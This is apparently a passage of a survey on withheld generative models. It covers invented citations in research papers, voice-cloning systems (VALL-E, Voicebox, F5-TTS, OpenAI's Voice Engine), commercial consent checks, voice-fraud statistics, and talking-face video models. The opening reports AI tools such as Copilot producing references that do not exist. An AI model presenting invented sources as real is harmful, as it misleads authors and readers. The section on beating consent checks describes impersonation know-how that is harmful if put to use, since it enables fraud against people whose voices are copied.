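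Wholly fake papers are a smaller part of the problem than the critics feared. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted an AI tool's output without checking it. A commentary in the journal *PNAS* shows how easily this can happen. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that Microsoft Copilot was given the identification numbers of the commentary's sources and asked to turn them into formatted references. Most of the resulting references could not be found in public databases, and the journal retracted the commentary in July 2026.

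Checks before publication catch only some of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint archive, got past its moderators. They also found that 85.3% of the invented references in preprints from bioRxiv, a biology archive, remained when those preprints appeared in journals.

The newest models are much better. Queen and Zou gave Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still did. The published record will take longer to improve. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so many papers from early 2026 were written with 2025 models. Older errors also remain in print. At the time of Topaz's audit, journals had not corrected or retracted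 98.4% of the affected papers.

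## Voice cloning research from Microsoft and Meta: VALL-E and Voicebox

In January 2023 Microsoft announced VALL-E, a model that could imitate a stranger's voice from a three-second recording. Meta announced a rival, Voicebox, in June 2023, and Microsoft presented VALL-E 2 a year later. Both companies published papers and audio samples but did not release the models. Seven months before announcing Voicebox, Meta had been more open with Galactica, whose weights anyone could download. Outside programmers began rebuilding the voice models from the papers, and in October 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere released a model that scored about as well as Voicebox.

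All these models do *zero-shot voice cloning*, which means imitating a voice from a few seconds of audio without further training on that speaker. YourTTS, an open model from 2022, could already do this, but its copies were much less convincing.

### VALL-E continues a recording

VALL-E treats speech roughly as GPT-2 treats text, predicting what comes next from what came before. But a recording is a long series of sound measurements, so the first step is to turn it into something like text. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with EnCodec, an audio compressor that Meta had published.

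A three-second sample contains 72,000 measurements at the quality VALL-E uses. EnCodec divides the sample into 225 frames, 75 per second, and describes each frame with eight codes, for a total of 1,800. Each code comes from a catalogue of 1,024 entries. The first code in a frame captures the rough sound, and each later code corrects the error left by the ones before it.

To clone a voice, VALL-E needs the sample's codes, the sample's transcript and the text of the new sentence. One part of the model predicts the first code of each new frame, one frame at a time, continuing from the sample. A second part adds the other seven codes in seven passes, each covering the whole sentence at once. Ten seconds of new speech therefore takes 750 predictions by the first part and seven passes by the second. EnCodec then turns the codes back into sound.

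The model picks up the speaker's voice, emotion and any room echo from the sample's codes, without a separate description of the speaker. Its main weakness was that it sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words.

### Voicebox fills a gap

Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Voicebox by hiding at least 70% of each recording and having the model restore the missing part from the full transcript and any surrounding speech. To clone a voice, a user places a sample of it before a blank stretch and supplies the text for both. Voicebox fills the blank with speech that matches the sample, while a smaller model sets the length of each speech sound. A user can also replace a few words in the middle of a real recording. VALL-E was not designed for that, because it uses only the speech before a gap.

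Voicebox works on a spectrogram, a grid that records the strength of a sound in each of 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. Three seconds of speech fill a grid of 300 × 80 = 24,000 numbers. The model produces these numbers by *flow matching*, which is related to the diffusion method behind Imagen. Both methods start from random noise, but in flow matching the model learns which way to move each number so that the noise changes into finished speech along a straight line.

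For each training example, the developers take a grid of real speech, *x*₁, and an equally large grid of noise, *x*₀. They mix the two in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

(Le and colleagues' version also leaves a negligible trace of noise at the end.) On a straight path, the correct direction is always *x*₁ − *x*₀. If one number in the grid is −1 in the noise and 3 in the real speech, the mixture at *t* = 0.25 is 0 and the correct direction is 4. The model predicts the direction from the mixture, *t*, the transcript and the speech that the developers left visible. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and correct directions over the hidden part of the recording.

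To make new speech, the model starts from pure noise, predicts a direction, moves the numbers a short way in that direction and repeats. A vocoder program then converts the resulting spectrogram into sound. Straight paths need few repetitions. When Le and colleagues limited each version to eight calls to the network, the one trained by flow matching on straight paths got 2.2% of words wrong, compared with 42.3% for the one trained by a standard diffusion method.

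### How convincing the copies were

Both teams tested their models on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, using speakers the models had not heard in training. They used two automatic measures. The *word error rate* is based on how many words differ between the intended text and a speech recogniser's transcript of the cloned speech. Real recordings scored 2.2% rather than zero because the recogniser makes mistakes. *Speaker similarity* is a score between −1 and 1, produced by a speaker-verification program that compares the voices in two clips. Pairs of real clips by the same person averaged 0.754.

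Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, while earlier systems had used at most 600 hours. With three-second voice samples, VALL-E had a word error rate of 5.9% and a voice similarity score of 0.580, compared with 7.7% and 0.337 for YourTTS. In a small test with 40 clips and six raters, listeners scored similarity from 1 to 5, giving VALL-E 4.38, real recordings 4.50 and YourTTS 3.45. On VCTK, a collection with more varied accents, VALL-E's rating fell to 3.81, compared with 4.29 for real speech. The team attributed the drop to too few accents in the audiobooks.

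The English version of Voicebox was also trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks. With three-second voice samples, it had a word error rate of 1.9% and a similarity score of 0.681. The speech recogniser made fewer errors on Voicebox's output than on real recordings, but this does not show that Voicebox sounded more human. Listeners rated real speech higher, at 4.01 against 3.71 for similarity and 3.98 against 3.78 for quality. Le and colleagues could not include VALL-E in this listening test because Microsoft had not made it available.

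Meta's researchers also trained a speech recogniser only on speech generated by Voicebox and tested it on real audiobook recordings. It got 2.6% of words wrong, compared with 2.2% for one trained on real speech and 20.4% for one trained on YourTTS's output. Voicebox's speech was evidently varied and realistic enough to stand in for human recordings.

Meta's claim that Voicebox was up to 20 times faster than VALL-E applies only to Voicebox's fastest setting. With two calls to the network, Voicebox made ten seconds of speech in about 0.31 seconds, while Meta's rebuilt version of VALL-E took 6.2 seconds. With 64 calls, Voicebox was 4% slower than VALL-E. The quality tests used 32 calls by default, so the best scores and the top speed came from different settings.

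### VALL-E 2 and "human parity"

Microsoft's second model, VALL-E 2, made fewer mistakes with words than the first. The original VALL-E chose its audio codes partly at random, because always choosing the likeliest ones could trap it in endless silence. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the new model stick to likelier codes and choose more freely only when a code had recurred too often among the last ten.

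Microsoft's researchers announced that VALL-E 2 was the first zero-shot system to reach *human parity*, meaning that it scored better than real recordings on word error rate and on listeners' ratings of naturalness and similarity to the speaker. It did so on LibriSpeech, where its word error rate was 1.5%, against 1.6% for the real recordings, and listeners rated it more natural by only 0.033 points on a scale from −3 to 3. It scored 4.61 for similarity. The real recordings scored 4.13, probably because people change their tone from one sentence to the next, while the model copies its sample closely.

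The results on VCTK do not quite support the claim. With three-second samples, VALL-E 2's best similarity rating was 4.47, the same as for real speech, so no version strictly met the definition. With ten-second samples, its best rating was 4.26, compared with 4.74 for real speech. On LibriSpeech, the automatic similarity score was 0.643 for VALL-E 2 and 0.779 for real speech, which also conflicts with the listeners' ratings.

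Chen, Liu and colleagues limited their claim to these two collections. The listening tests covered 40 speakers from one and 60 from the other, all reading aloud, so the results are weak evidence about how the model would sound in a phone call, where people hesitate, laugh and interrupt each other.

### What the companies said

Microsoft never said outright that it was withholding the first VALL-E for safety. *VALL-E Family*, Microsoft's project page, said it was "for research demonstration purposes only" and warned that people could use the model to fool voice identification or impersonate someone. An AI Business reporter noted in *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* that Microsoft had released no code and guessed that this risk might be the reason.

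For VALL-E 2, Microsoft repeated the warning and wrote that it had "no plans" to put the model into a product or give the public access. The company said any real-world version should include a way to confirm that speakers had agreed to the use of their voices, and a detector for synthetic speech. Live Science wrote in its headline that the speech generator "reaches human parity" and called it "too dangerous to release", which is stronger than Microsoft's wording.

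Meta was more explicit about why it withheld Voicebox. In a research post of 16 June, *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta AI said it was withholding the model and its code because of "the potential risks of misuse". The Independent pointed out that Meta had not named any specific harms. In a newsroom post for general readers, also titled *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta looked forward to visually impaired people hearing messages in their friends' voices, but did not mention that it was withholding the model.

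Neither company published an experiment on misuse, such as a test of whether a clone could get past a bank's voice check or deceive a relative. The similarity scores are the closest evidence, because they come from the kind of program that checks speakers' identities. They show that clones had become much harder to distinguish from the real person, but not how many would pass a given check. The danger was plausible, and the press was already warning about scam calls in cloned voices.

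### Meta's detector

Meta did not release Voicebox, but it described a detector for Voicebox-generated speech that it called "highly effective". Le and colleagues trained the detector to distinguish real audiobook clips from clips in which Voicebox had regenerated between 30% and 90% of the speech.

| Share of the clip that Voicebox regenerated | Accuracy against original recordings | Accuracy against real speech passed through the vocoder |
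|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% |
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% |

The detector's perfect scores are misleading. Le and colleagues thought the detector was most likely recognising traces of the vocoder. When they passed the real recordings through the same vocoder, those traces no longer distinguished real speech from generated speech, and accuracy fell. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

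The detector did worst on lightly edited clips, missing 32% of those in which Voicebox had regenerated 30% of the speech. These clips are the most like a forgery that changes a few words of a genuine recording, which Voicebox was better suited to making than VALL-E. The team blamed its simple scoring method, which averaged results over a whole clip even when most of it was real, so a better method might catch more.

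Both tests used clean audiobook recordings, and the only synthetic speech in them came from Voicebox, so they do not show whether the detector would work over a phone line or on speech from another model. The detector would have been more useful alongside a public release, because while Meta withheld Voicebox, hardly anyone outside the company could produce the audio it was meant to catch.

### Rebuilding the models

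Code for an outside version of Voicebox appeared within three days of Meta's announcement. Ecosyste.ms' *Voicebox*, a catalogue entry for the project, gives its last update as 19 June 2023. At 646 kilobytes, the project was far too small to contain trained weights, so users would have had to train the model themselves.

VALL-E attracted more interest. According to Ecosyste.ms, 2,939 people had bookmarked one unofficial version by October 2024. The developer of another version, on GitHub, wrote that it could be trained on a single graphics processor, but declined to share well-trained models "to avoid abuse". Connor Leahy had similarly withheld his copy of GPT-2.

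Other programmers went further and produced working copies. In April 2024 a user of GitHub's *Plachtaa/VALL-E-X*, an open version of Microsoft's multilingual VALL-E X, asked how to generate long recordings faster. By December 2024 the maintainer of git.ecker.tech's *VALL'E* was offering a public demo. This evidence doesn't show how good the copies were.

*VALL E Revisited* (2024) rebuilt VALL-E from Microsoft's description and trained a smaller version on 221 hours of speech in two languages. This was difficult because part of the model was unstable in training and the settings for generating speech needed careful tuning.

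The best-documented open counterpart to Voicebox is F5-TTS. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) kept Voicebox's gap-filling and flow matching but dropped the separate model for the length of each sound. Instead, they padded the text with blank symbols until it was as long as the speech, and the network learned the timing itself. They trained it on about 95,000 hours of public English and Chinese recordings and released the code and weights in October 2024. They also compared it with other systems, including CosyVoice, an open model from July 2024.

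| Model | Announced | Weights | Word error rate (real speech) | Similarity (real speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | Withheld | 5.9% (2.2%) | 0.580 (0.754) |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Withheld | 1.9% (2.2%) | 0.662 (0.754) |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | Withheld | 2.4% (2.2%) | 0.643 (0.754) |
| CosyVoice | July 2024 | Open | 3.6% (2.2%) | 0.66 (0.69) |
| F5-TTS | October 2024 | Open | 2.4% (2.2%) | 0.66 (0.69) |

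These scores are only roughly comparable. Earlier teams had not released their lists of voice samples, so Chen, Niu and colleagues built a new test set from similar audiobook clips lasting 4 to 10 seconds. VALL-E's similarity score measures how closely the clone matches a compressed copy of the sample. This is an easier test, and Voicebox scored 0.681 on it. The VALL-E 2 figure is the one Chen, Niu and colleagues list, which differs from the 1.5% in Microsoft's paper.

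On these figures, the lag before a comparable open model appeared was about 18 months for VALL-E (CosyVoice) and 16 months for Voicebox (F5-TTS). If the open version of VALL-E X worked as well as the original, the lag for VALL-E was 15 months or less. For people who would accept a cruder imitation, there was no lag, because YourTTS was already open.

F5-TTS came close to meeting Microsoft's definition of human parity only about four months after VALL-E 2, though on a different English test. Listeners rated its speech 0.31 points more natural than real recordings, and scored its similarity to the speaker at 3.89, against 3.91 for the recordings. Its word error rate was 1.83%, lower than the recordings' 2.06%. It could generate ten seconds of speech in 1.5 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

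In 2026, anyone with a good home computer can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Much of the research has turned to speed. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) introduced a streaming system that starts to play speech before the model has finished the sentence. *X-Pred MeanFlow for Streaming Token-to-Mel Speech Decoding* (September 2026) is also about streaming and still cites Voicebox and F5-TTS. Faster generation makes voice assistants more pleasant to use, but it would also help someone hold a live phone conversation in another person's voice.

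### How much a paper without weights holds back

Microsoft and Meta published nearly all of their methods. Their papers gave the size of each network, the training settings and the amount of training speech. VALL-E's training recordings and EnCodec were also public. Meta's researchers had their own working version of VALL-E within about five months of Microsoft's announcement, so withholding the weights did little to stop a capable laboratory.

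F5-TTS came 16 months after Voicebox, a gap several times as long as the 91 days between Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The cost of computing does not explain the wait. Chen, Niu and colleagues trained F5-TTS on eight Nvidia A100 chips in just over a week, and renting those roughly 1,400 chip-hours would have cost perhaps $3,000. The amount of training speech needed was not a great obstacle either, since Chen, Liu and colleagues found that VALL-E 2 did nearly as well on LibriSpeech with 10,000 hours as with 50,000.

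Skill probably mattered more. Before building F5-TTS, the team tried to reproduce E2 TTS, a simplified descendant of Voicebox. A small version trained on Mandarin kept failing on 7% of the test sentences, and the team had to change how the network handled text. A scammer with the Voicebox paper and a rented computer would have struggled with these problems, but can use F5-TTS without having to solve them.

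Withholding Voicebox's weights therefore probably delayed some misuse, though by less than 16 months. Commercial services already sold voice cloning, and anyone who could get past their checks did not need Voicebox. The case for withholding VALL-E 2 was weaker, because by June 2024 other teams had the designs and were close to matching it.

Some of those teams drew different conclusions from the risk. Chen, Niu and colleagues warned about "spoofing voice identification", the same phrase Microsoft had used, and wrote that watermarks and a detection model should be "imperative", but they still released the weights. A watermark offers little protection once the weights are public, because a person who runs the model at home can usually remove the step that adds it.

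Microsoft and Meta could have delayed others for longer by also leaving the method out of their papers. The gain would have been uncertain, because flow matching was already public before Voicebox, and *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) later made it easier to use. Secrecy would also have hindered people working on protection. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), a paper on making a cloning model unlearn particular speakers' voices, uses Voicebox's published design as background. Unlearning could help a company that runs a cloning service, but it would not protect a person whose voice someone copies with weights downloaded before the unlearning.

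## OpenAI's Voice Engine

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and said it would not release it widely for now. Microsoft and Meta had never released VALL-E and Voicebox, but OpenAI had already been using Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken answers for six months. It withheld the option to upload a recording and get a copy of the voice until December 2025, when selected business customers got access. In the meantime, several other companies sold voice cloning and only required customers to tick a box.

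### In use before the announcement

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022, at about the time Microsoft was finishing VALL-E. OpenAI's fullest history of the model is *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, posted on 7 June 2024. Voice Engine is a diffusion model, like Imagen, and does zero-shot cloning, like VALL-E. The same model therefore produces both stock voices and clones of strangers' voices, depending only on whose recording it is given.

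OpenAI first tested the model internally on public and private voice samples. From the summer of 2023 it demonstrated the model to senior policymakers in several countries and discussed its risks with them. In September 2023 it used Voice Engine to add Voice Mode to ChatGPT, with the voices of actors it had begun casting in May. In November it opened a speech API that let developers have text read aloud in one of six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. Simon Willison, a programmer who had built a tool on this API, had not realised that the model was a voice cloner with a fixed set of samples. He wrote in a 2024 note on OpenAI's post, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, that the use of 15-second samples "really surprised" him.

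Late in 2023 OpenAI also began letting a few partners clone voices they chose. It planned a wider launch for 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to a draft announcement seen by TechCrunch and described in All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*. About 100 trusted developers would have had access first, with priority for applications that had a "social benefit". OpenAI had already set prices of $15 per million characters for standard voices and $30 for high-quality ones. Edwards (2024) reported in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet* that OpenAI postponed the launch at the last moment after thinking more about the ethical implications. Three weeks later it announced the model but offered no way to sign up.

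### The preview of March 2024

In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it was choosing "to preview but not widely release this technology at this time" because of the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. The post included audio samples and accounts of how partners had used the model, but no measurements of how often cloned voices fooled listeners or voice-checking programs. Microsoft and Meta had published more evidence about their own models.

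The partners' uses were mostly benign, and some were impressive. HeyGen, a video company, translated people's speech into other languages in their own voices. Dimagi, which makes software for community health workers, gave them spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. This was possible because Voice Engine needed only a short sample, and a patient who can no longer speak cannot record hours of new audio. The same feature would let a scammer copy someone's voice from a clip on their social media page.

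### What the safeguards could stop

OpenAI made its partners accept several conditions and added technical measures of its own.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| No impersonation without consent or legal right | Misuse by partners who want to keep their access | Misuse by someone willing to break a contract |
| Explicit, informed consent from the speaker | Careless cloning of people nobody asked | False claims of consent, unless OpenAI checks them |
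| No tools that let a partner's users make their own voices | Anonymous customers uploading a stranger's voice | Misuse by the partner's own staff |
| Telling the audience that the voice is AI-generated | Honest misunderstandings | Fraud, because a swindler will not tell |
| A watermark in the audio | Disputes over whether a clip came from Voice Engine | Deception during a phone call, or clips from other models |
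| Monitoring by OpenAI | Repeated or obvious abuse | A plea for help that reads like a line from a film script |

These conditions probably worked mainly because the partners were few and OpenAI had picked them. For a wide release, OpenAI thought companies would also need to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and to keep a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. Such a list could protect a president, but not a private person such as a grandson whose voice a caller imitates to deceive his grandmother.

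OpenAI also urged banks and other institutions to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and governments to explore policies protecting people's voices. It wanted the public to learn that AI content can deceive, and developers to speed up work on tracing where audio and video come from. The advice to banks was the most useful because it would protect accounts from voice clones made with any company's model, though it would not protect people from calls that imitate a relative's voice.

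### Who can clone a voice with OpenAI's products

OpenAI kept to its decision even after it had a newer way to generate speech. The public could use GPT-4o, which generates audio directly, only with preset voices. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing our next generation audio models* that it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. Two months later, only a short list of partners could do so, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025).

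OpenAI began supporting custom voices for "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025 (*Changelog*, 2026). In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) described this as broader access and gave safe use as the reason for the limit. The announcement did not mention Voice Engine by name. OpenAI had released the voice cloning it once withheld, but it used newer speech models and did not release the original one.

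As of December 2026, a company must still go through OpenAI's sales team to clone a voice with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's instructions do not list the eligibility criteria. An approved customer uploads two recordings of the speaker. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, consenting to the use of their voice. The second is a voice sample of up to 60 seconds. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices do not match. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices.

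Since 16 October 2026, any API customer has been able to create a voice from a written description, such as a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch, without using a recording. OpenAI prohibits requests to imitate a named person. ChatGPT users still choose from preset voices. On 31 July, OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to speech from its latest voice model, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Its public verification tool can now detect the watermark in supported files, which helps a journalist checking a suspicious clip more than someone on the telephone.

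On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will shut off two older models and tts-1, the speech model with preset voices that it has sold to developers since 2023, as Snell (2026) reported in *OpenAI silences familiar voices*. OpenAI described the shutdown as part of its normal upgrades and gave no safety reason.

### What other companies sold

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, the startup ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that ElevenLabs had recently raised $80 million and claimed more than 40% of the Fortune 500 as users. Its service cost $11 a month for 100,000 characters, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. That is about seven times OpenAI's planned price for standard voices.

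A year later the non-profit Consumer Reports tested how hard it was to clone someone's voice without permission. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, using products from six companies. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps to prevent unauthorized cloning.

| Product | Check on the speaker's consent, March 2025 | Price of a clone |
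|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar declaration | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live | $1 |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Free |

Resemble AI's check failed when the researchers played a recording from a computer into the microphone, so NBC Miami counted five products with safeguards that were easy to get around. Even Descript's statement could be faked by cloning the voice with another service and having the clone read it. OpenAI's consent sentence, which it publishes in full, may have the same weakness. This makes the limit to approved customers more important, since a fraudster would also need the sales team's approval.

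The test shows that ordinary customers could easily make unauthorised clones. It used one employee's voice and tested only whether customers could make clones, so it cannot show how many listeners the clones would deceive or how many customers abused the products. Four of the companies asked only for a name and an email address at sign-up, Claburn reported in The Register.

Larger companies have since entered the market, and voice cloning from a recording is now a common AI product. As of 2026, xAI lets US customers outside Illinois upload a voice sample and use the cloned voice immediately. Google's *Voice replication* describes a similar feature for developers who use its Gemini models.

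### How much fraud uses cloned voices

The best-known political misuse of voice cloning happened in January 2024, two months before OpenAI's announcement. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote. A political consultant admitted to organising the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, fined him $6 million. In February, the FCC banned robocalls that use AI-generated voices. If the service that cloned Biden's voice had used a no-go list like the one OpenAI proposed, the list would probably have blocked the clone.

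Money lost to cloned voices is much harder to count. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted AI-related complaints separately in its figures for 2025. People filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losing $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That was about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported across all complaints.

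Only a small part of the $893 million clearly involved cloned voices. Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that businesses lost more than $30 million to schemes that used AI-written emails and voice cloning, but this figure does not separate the two. Investment scams made up $632 million, and some may have used a celebrity's cloned voice, but the totals do not count those separately.

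The FBI warned that its AI figures could be too low, since a victim has to notice the AI and report it. The figures could also be too high, because a frightened person on a bad line may mistake an actor for a clone. Scammers were calling grandparents and pretending to be their grandchildren long before they could use AI. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a tearful call from his "son", who said he was in jail after a car accident. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that he was about to send money when his real son called. A victim's memory of such a call can't establish how the voice was made.

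Other sources show that fraud is a large problem but do not isolate voice cloning. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $3.5 billion lost to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. These impostors include fake officials and companies, many of whom never speak to the victim. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) surveyed more than 5,100 adults, about 6% of whom had lost money that year. Its total is over three times the FBI's, which suggests that most victims never complain to the FBI. But the estimate rests on roughly 300 victims, so a few very large losses could change it a great deal.

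The FBI's $5 million is therefore best treated as a minimum for family distress calls in the United States. The true figure could be many times higher, and nobody has good enough data to tell how fast it has grown since 2024.

### Did holding back make a difference?

Withholding Voice Engine made almost no difference to a determined swindler. ElevenLabs' voice-cloning service was already on sale when OpenAI announced Voice Engine, and the open models CosyVoice and F5-TTS followed within seven months. OpenAI's lower price would hardly have mattered either. A call of 1,000 characters would have cost about 11 cents at ElevenLabs' rate and 1.5 cents at OpenAI's, and both are trivial compared with the thousands of dollars a swindler hopes to get.

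BGR argued that the delay was right anyway, because ChatGPT's huge audience would have used an easy voice-cloning tool to fake recordings of friends and celebrities. It cited the many deepfakes that followed ChatGPT's image generator in 2025. This is a good argument against adding voice cloning to ChatGPT, but a weaker one against the launch OpenAI called off, which would have begun with about 100 developers.

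Another defence of the delay is that it gave society time to prepare, but a year later federal lawmakers had made little use of any extra time. OpenAI's refusal did make news. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) carried an Associated Press story about it the same day, and a warning probably carries more weight from a company that is giving up sales. But the FCC had banned AI robocalls before the announcement, and OpenAI had been briefing policymakers since the previous summer. In March 2025, a year after the preview, Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out that no federal law specifically prohibited faking a person's voice without consent. The FTC's rule against impersonation covered government officials and businesses but not private individuals.

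OpenAI itself gained more from the delay. When it opened cloning to customers in December 2025, it required a spoken consent statement and a matching sample, a stricter check than the ticked boxes at four of the six companies Consumer Reports had tested. It could probably have built that check sooner, since Descript already had one by March 2025. Because other companies sold voice clones, the wait prevented little fraud, but it also did the public little harm, since patients who wanted their voices back could buy a clone elsewhere.

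## Talking faces and human video: VASA-1, EMO and OmniHuman-1

In April 2024, within three weeks of OpenAI's Voice Engine preview, Microsoft announced VASA-1, a model that turns one photograph and a recording of speech into a video of the person talking. If the recording used a cloned voice, such a model could make someone appear to say almost anything. Microsoft withheld VASA-1, but Hallo, an open model for the same task, followed in June. Microsoft began offering VASA-1 to business customers in November 2025. Alibaba's EMO and ByteDance's OmniHuman-1 perform similar tasks. OpenAI and ByteDance have released general video generators but restricted the features that animate real people.

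### How a photograph becomes a video

VASA-1 generates only the movements of a talking face from the sound, then applies them to the photograph, instead of predicting every pixel. Xu, Yang and colleagues (*VASA-1*, 2024) first trained an encoder that splits a picture of a face into four parts: a three-dimensional map of its appearance, a code for the person's identity, the position of the head, and the facial expression, including the lips, gaze and blinking. A decoder turns the four parts back into a picture.

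The hard part is keeping expression, head position and identity separate. Suppose one frame of a video shows a woman smiling and facing left, and another shows her frowning and facing right. Two swaps should both show her frowning and facing left: giving the second frame the first one's head position, and giving the first frame the second one's expression. If the expression code also contains information about head position, the two results differ, and training penalises the difference. The team also put one person's movements on another person's face and penalised any change in the second person's identity that a face-recognition program detected. This raised the score for preserving identity from 0.72 to 0.80.

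A separate diffusion model generates the movements. It works like Imagen, but removes noise from a sequence of head positions and expressions instead of from a picture. It processes a long recording in short windows, starting each from the last few movements of the previous one so that the head does not jump. Users can also adjust the gaze direction, distance from the camera and mood. The decoder then combines each movement with the appearance and identity from the photograph to make one frame.

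To make the lips follow the speech more closely, the network predicts the movements with and without the audio, and the software exaggerates the difference. Leaving out a similar term for gaze, the calculation is:

guided movement = *m*(with audio) + *λ* × [*m*(with audio) − *m*(without audio)]

Xu and colleagues set *λ* to 0.5. If the network would open the mouth by 10 millimetres with the audio and 6 without it, guidance adds half the difference, so the mouth opens by 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 12 millimetres. Higher settings exaggerated the mouth and made the head jitter during fast speech.

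### How realistic VASA-1 was

VASA-1 produces video at 512 by 512 pixels. On a desktop computer with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, it ran fast enough for a video call, making 45 frames a second from recorded audio and up to 40 from live audio, with a starting delay of 170 milliseconds.

Xu and colleagues compared VASA-1 with three earlier systems, including SadTalker, an open model from 2023. One of their tests used 32 one-minute clips of 17 people, mostly from online lessons and lectures.

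| Measure | SadTalker | VASA-1 | Real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between lips and speech (higher is better) | 5.50 | 7.96 | 7.19 |
| Match between head movement and speech (higher is better) | 0.383 | 0.465 | 0.559 |
| Amount of head movement | 0.252 | 0.316 | 0.405 |
| FVD, a video version of the FID score (lower is better) | 214.5 | 105.9 | 29.3 |

VASA-1 scored higher than real video on how well the lips matched the speech, but only because of the exaggeration. Without it (*λ* = 0), VASA-1 scored 7.13, slightly below real video. On the other measures, it fell well short of real footage but clearly beat SadTalker. All these scores were computed automatically, and the team did not test how often viewers mistook the videos for real ones, which would have been the most useful evidence about deception.

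### Microsoft's condition for a release

Microsoft wrote on the VASA-1 project page that it had no plans to release a demo, an API, a product or further technical details "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with proper regulations. No company could literally meet this condition, because nobody can be certain how other people will use a product. Microsoft also did not specify which regulations it meant.

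The stated danger was impersonation. SiliconANGLE (2024) gave the example of a user uploading a headshot of Donald Trump and a short clip of his voice. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged the risk but said the videos still contained visible flaws and that they had trained a detector to tell VASA-1's output from real video with 97.8% accuracy.

That figure is less useful than it looks. Xu and colleagues did not describe the test set or report how the detector performed on other models' videos. Even if it were equally accurate on real and fake video, it would raise many false alarms, since most video is real. If one call in 1,000 were fake, the detector would flag about 22 genuine calls for each fake one. The researchers were also training more general detectors on VASA-1's videos, and found in early work that this helped the detectors recognise other kinds of forgery.

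### EMO and OmniHuman-1

Alibaba announced EMO in February 2024, two months before VASA-1. Unlike VASA-1, it generates the video frames directly. In *EMO*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the weights of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022, and added layers that respond to sound and keep successive frames consistent. They trained the model on about 250 hours of talking and singing video from the internet, plus two existing datasets. EMO could make a portrait speak or sing for the full length of an audio recording.

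EMO was much slower than VASA-1. It needed about 15 seconds to make 12 frames, while VASA-1 needed about a third of a second, though the hardware may have differed. At that speed, EMO would take about half an hour to make a one-minute video at 25 frames a second, so it was usable for a fake video message but not for a live conversation.

Alibaba did not publish EMO's weights, but it added the model to its Tongyi app in April 2024. Users could animate a photograph with songs and clips that Alibaba supplied, but at first they could not use their own audio. This restriction blocked the most obvious kind of fraud, which requires choosing what the person in the photograph says.

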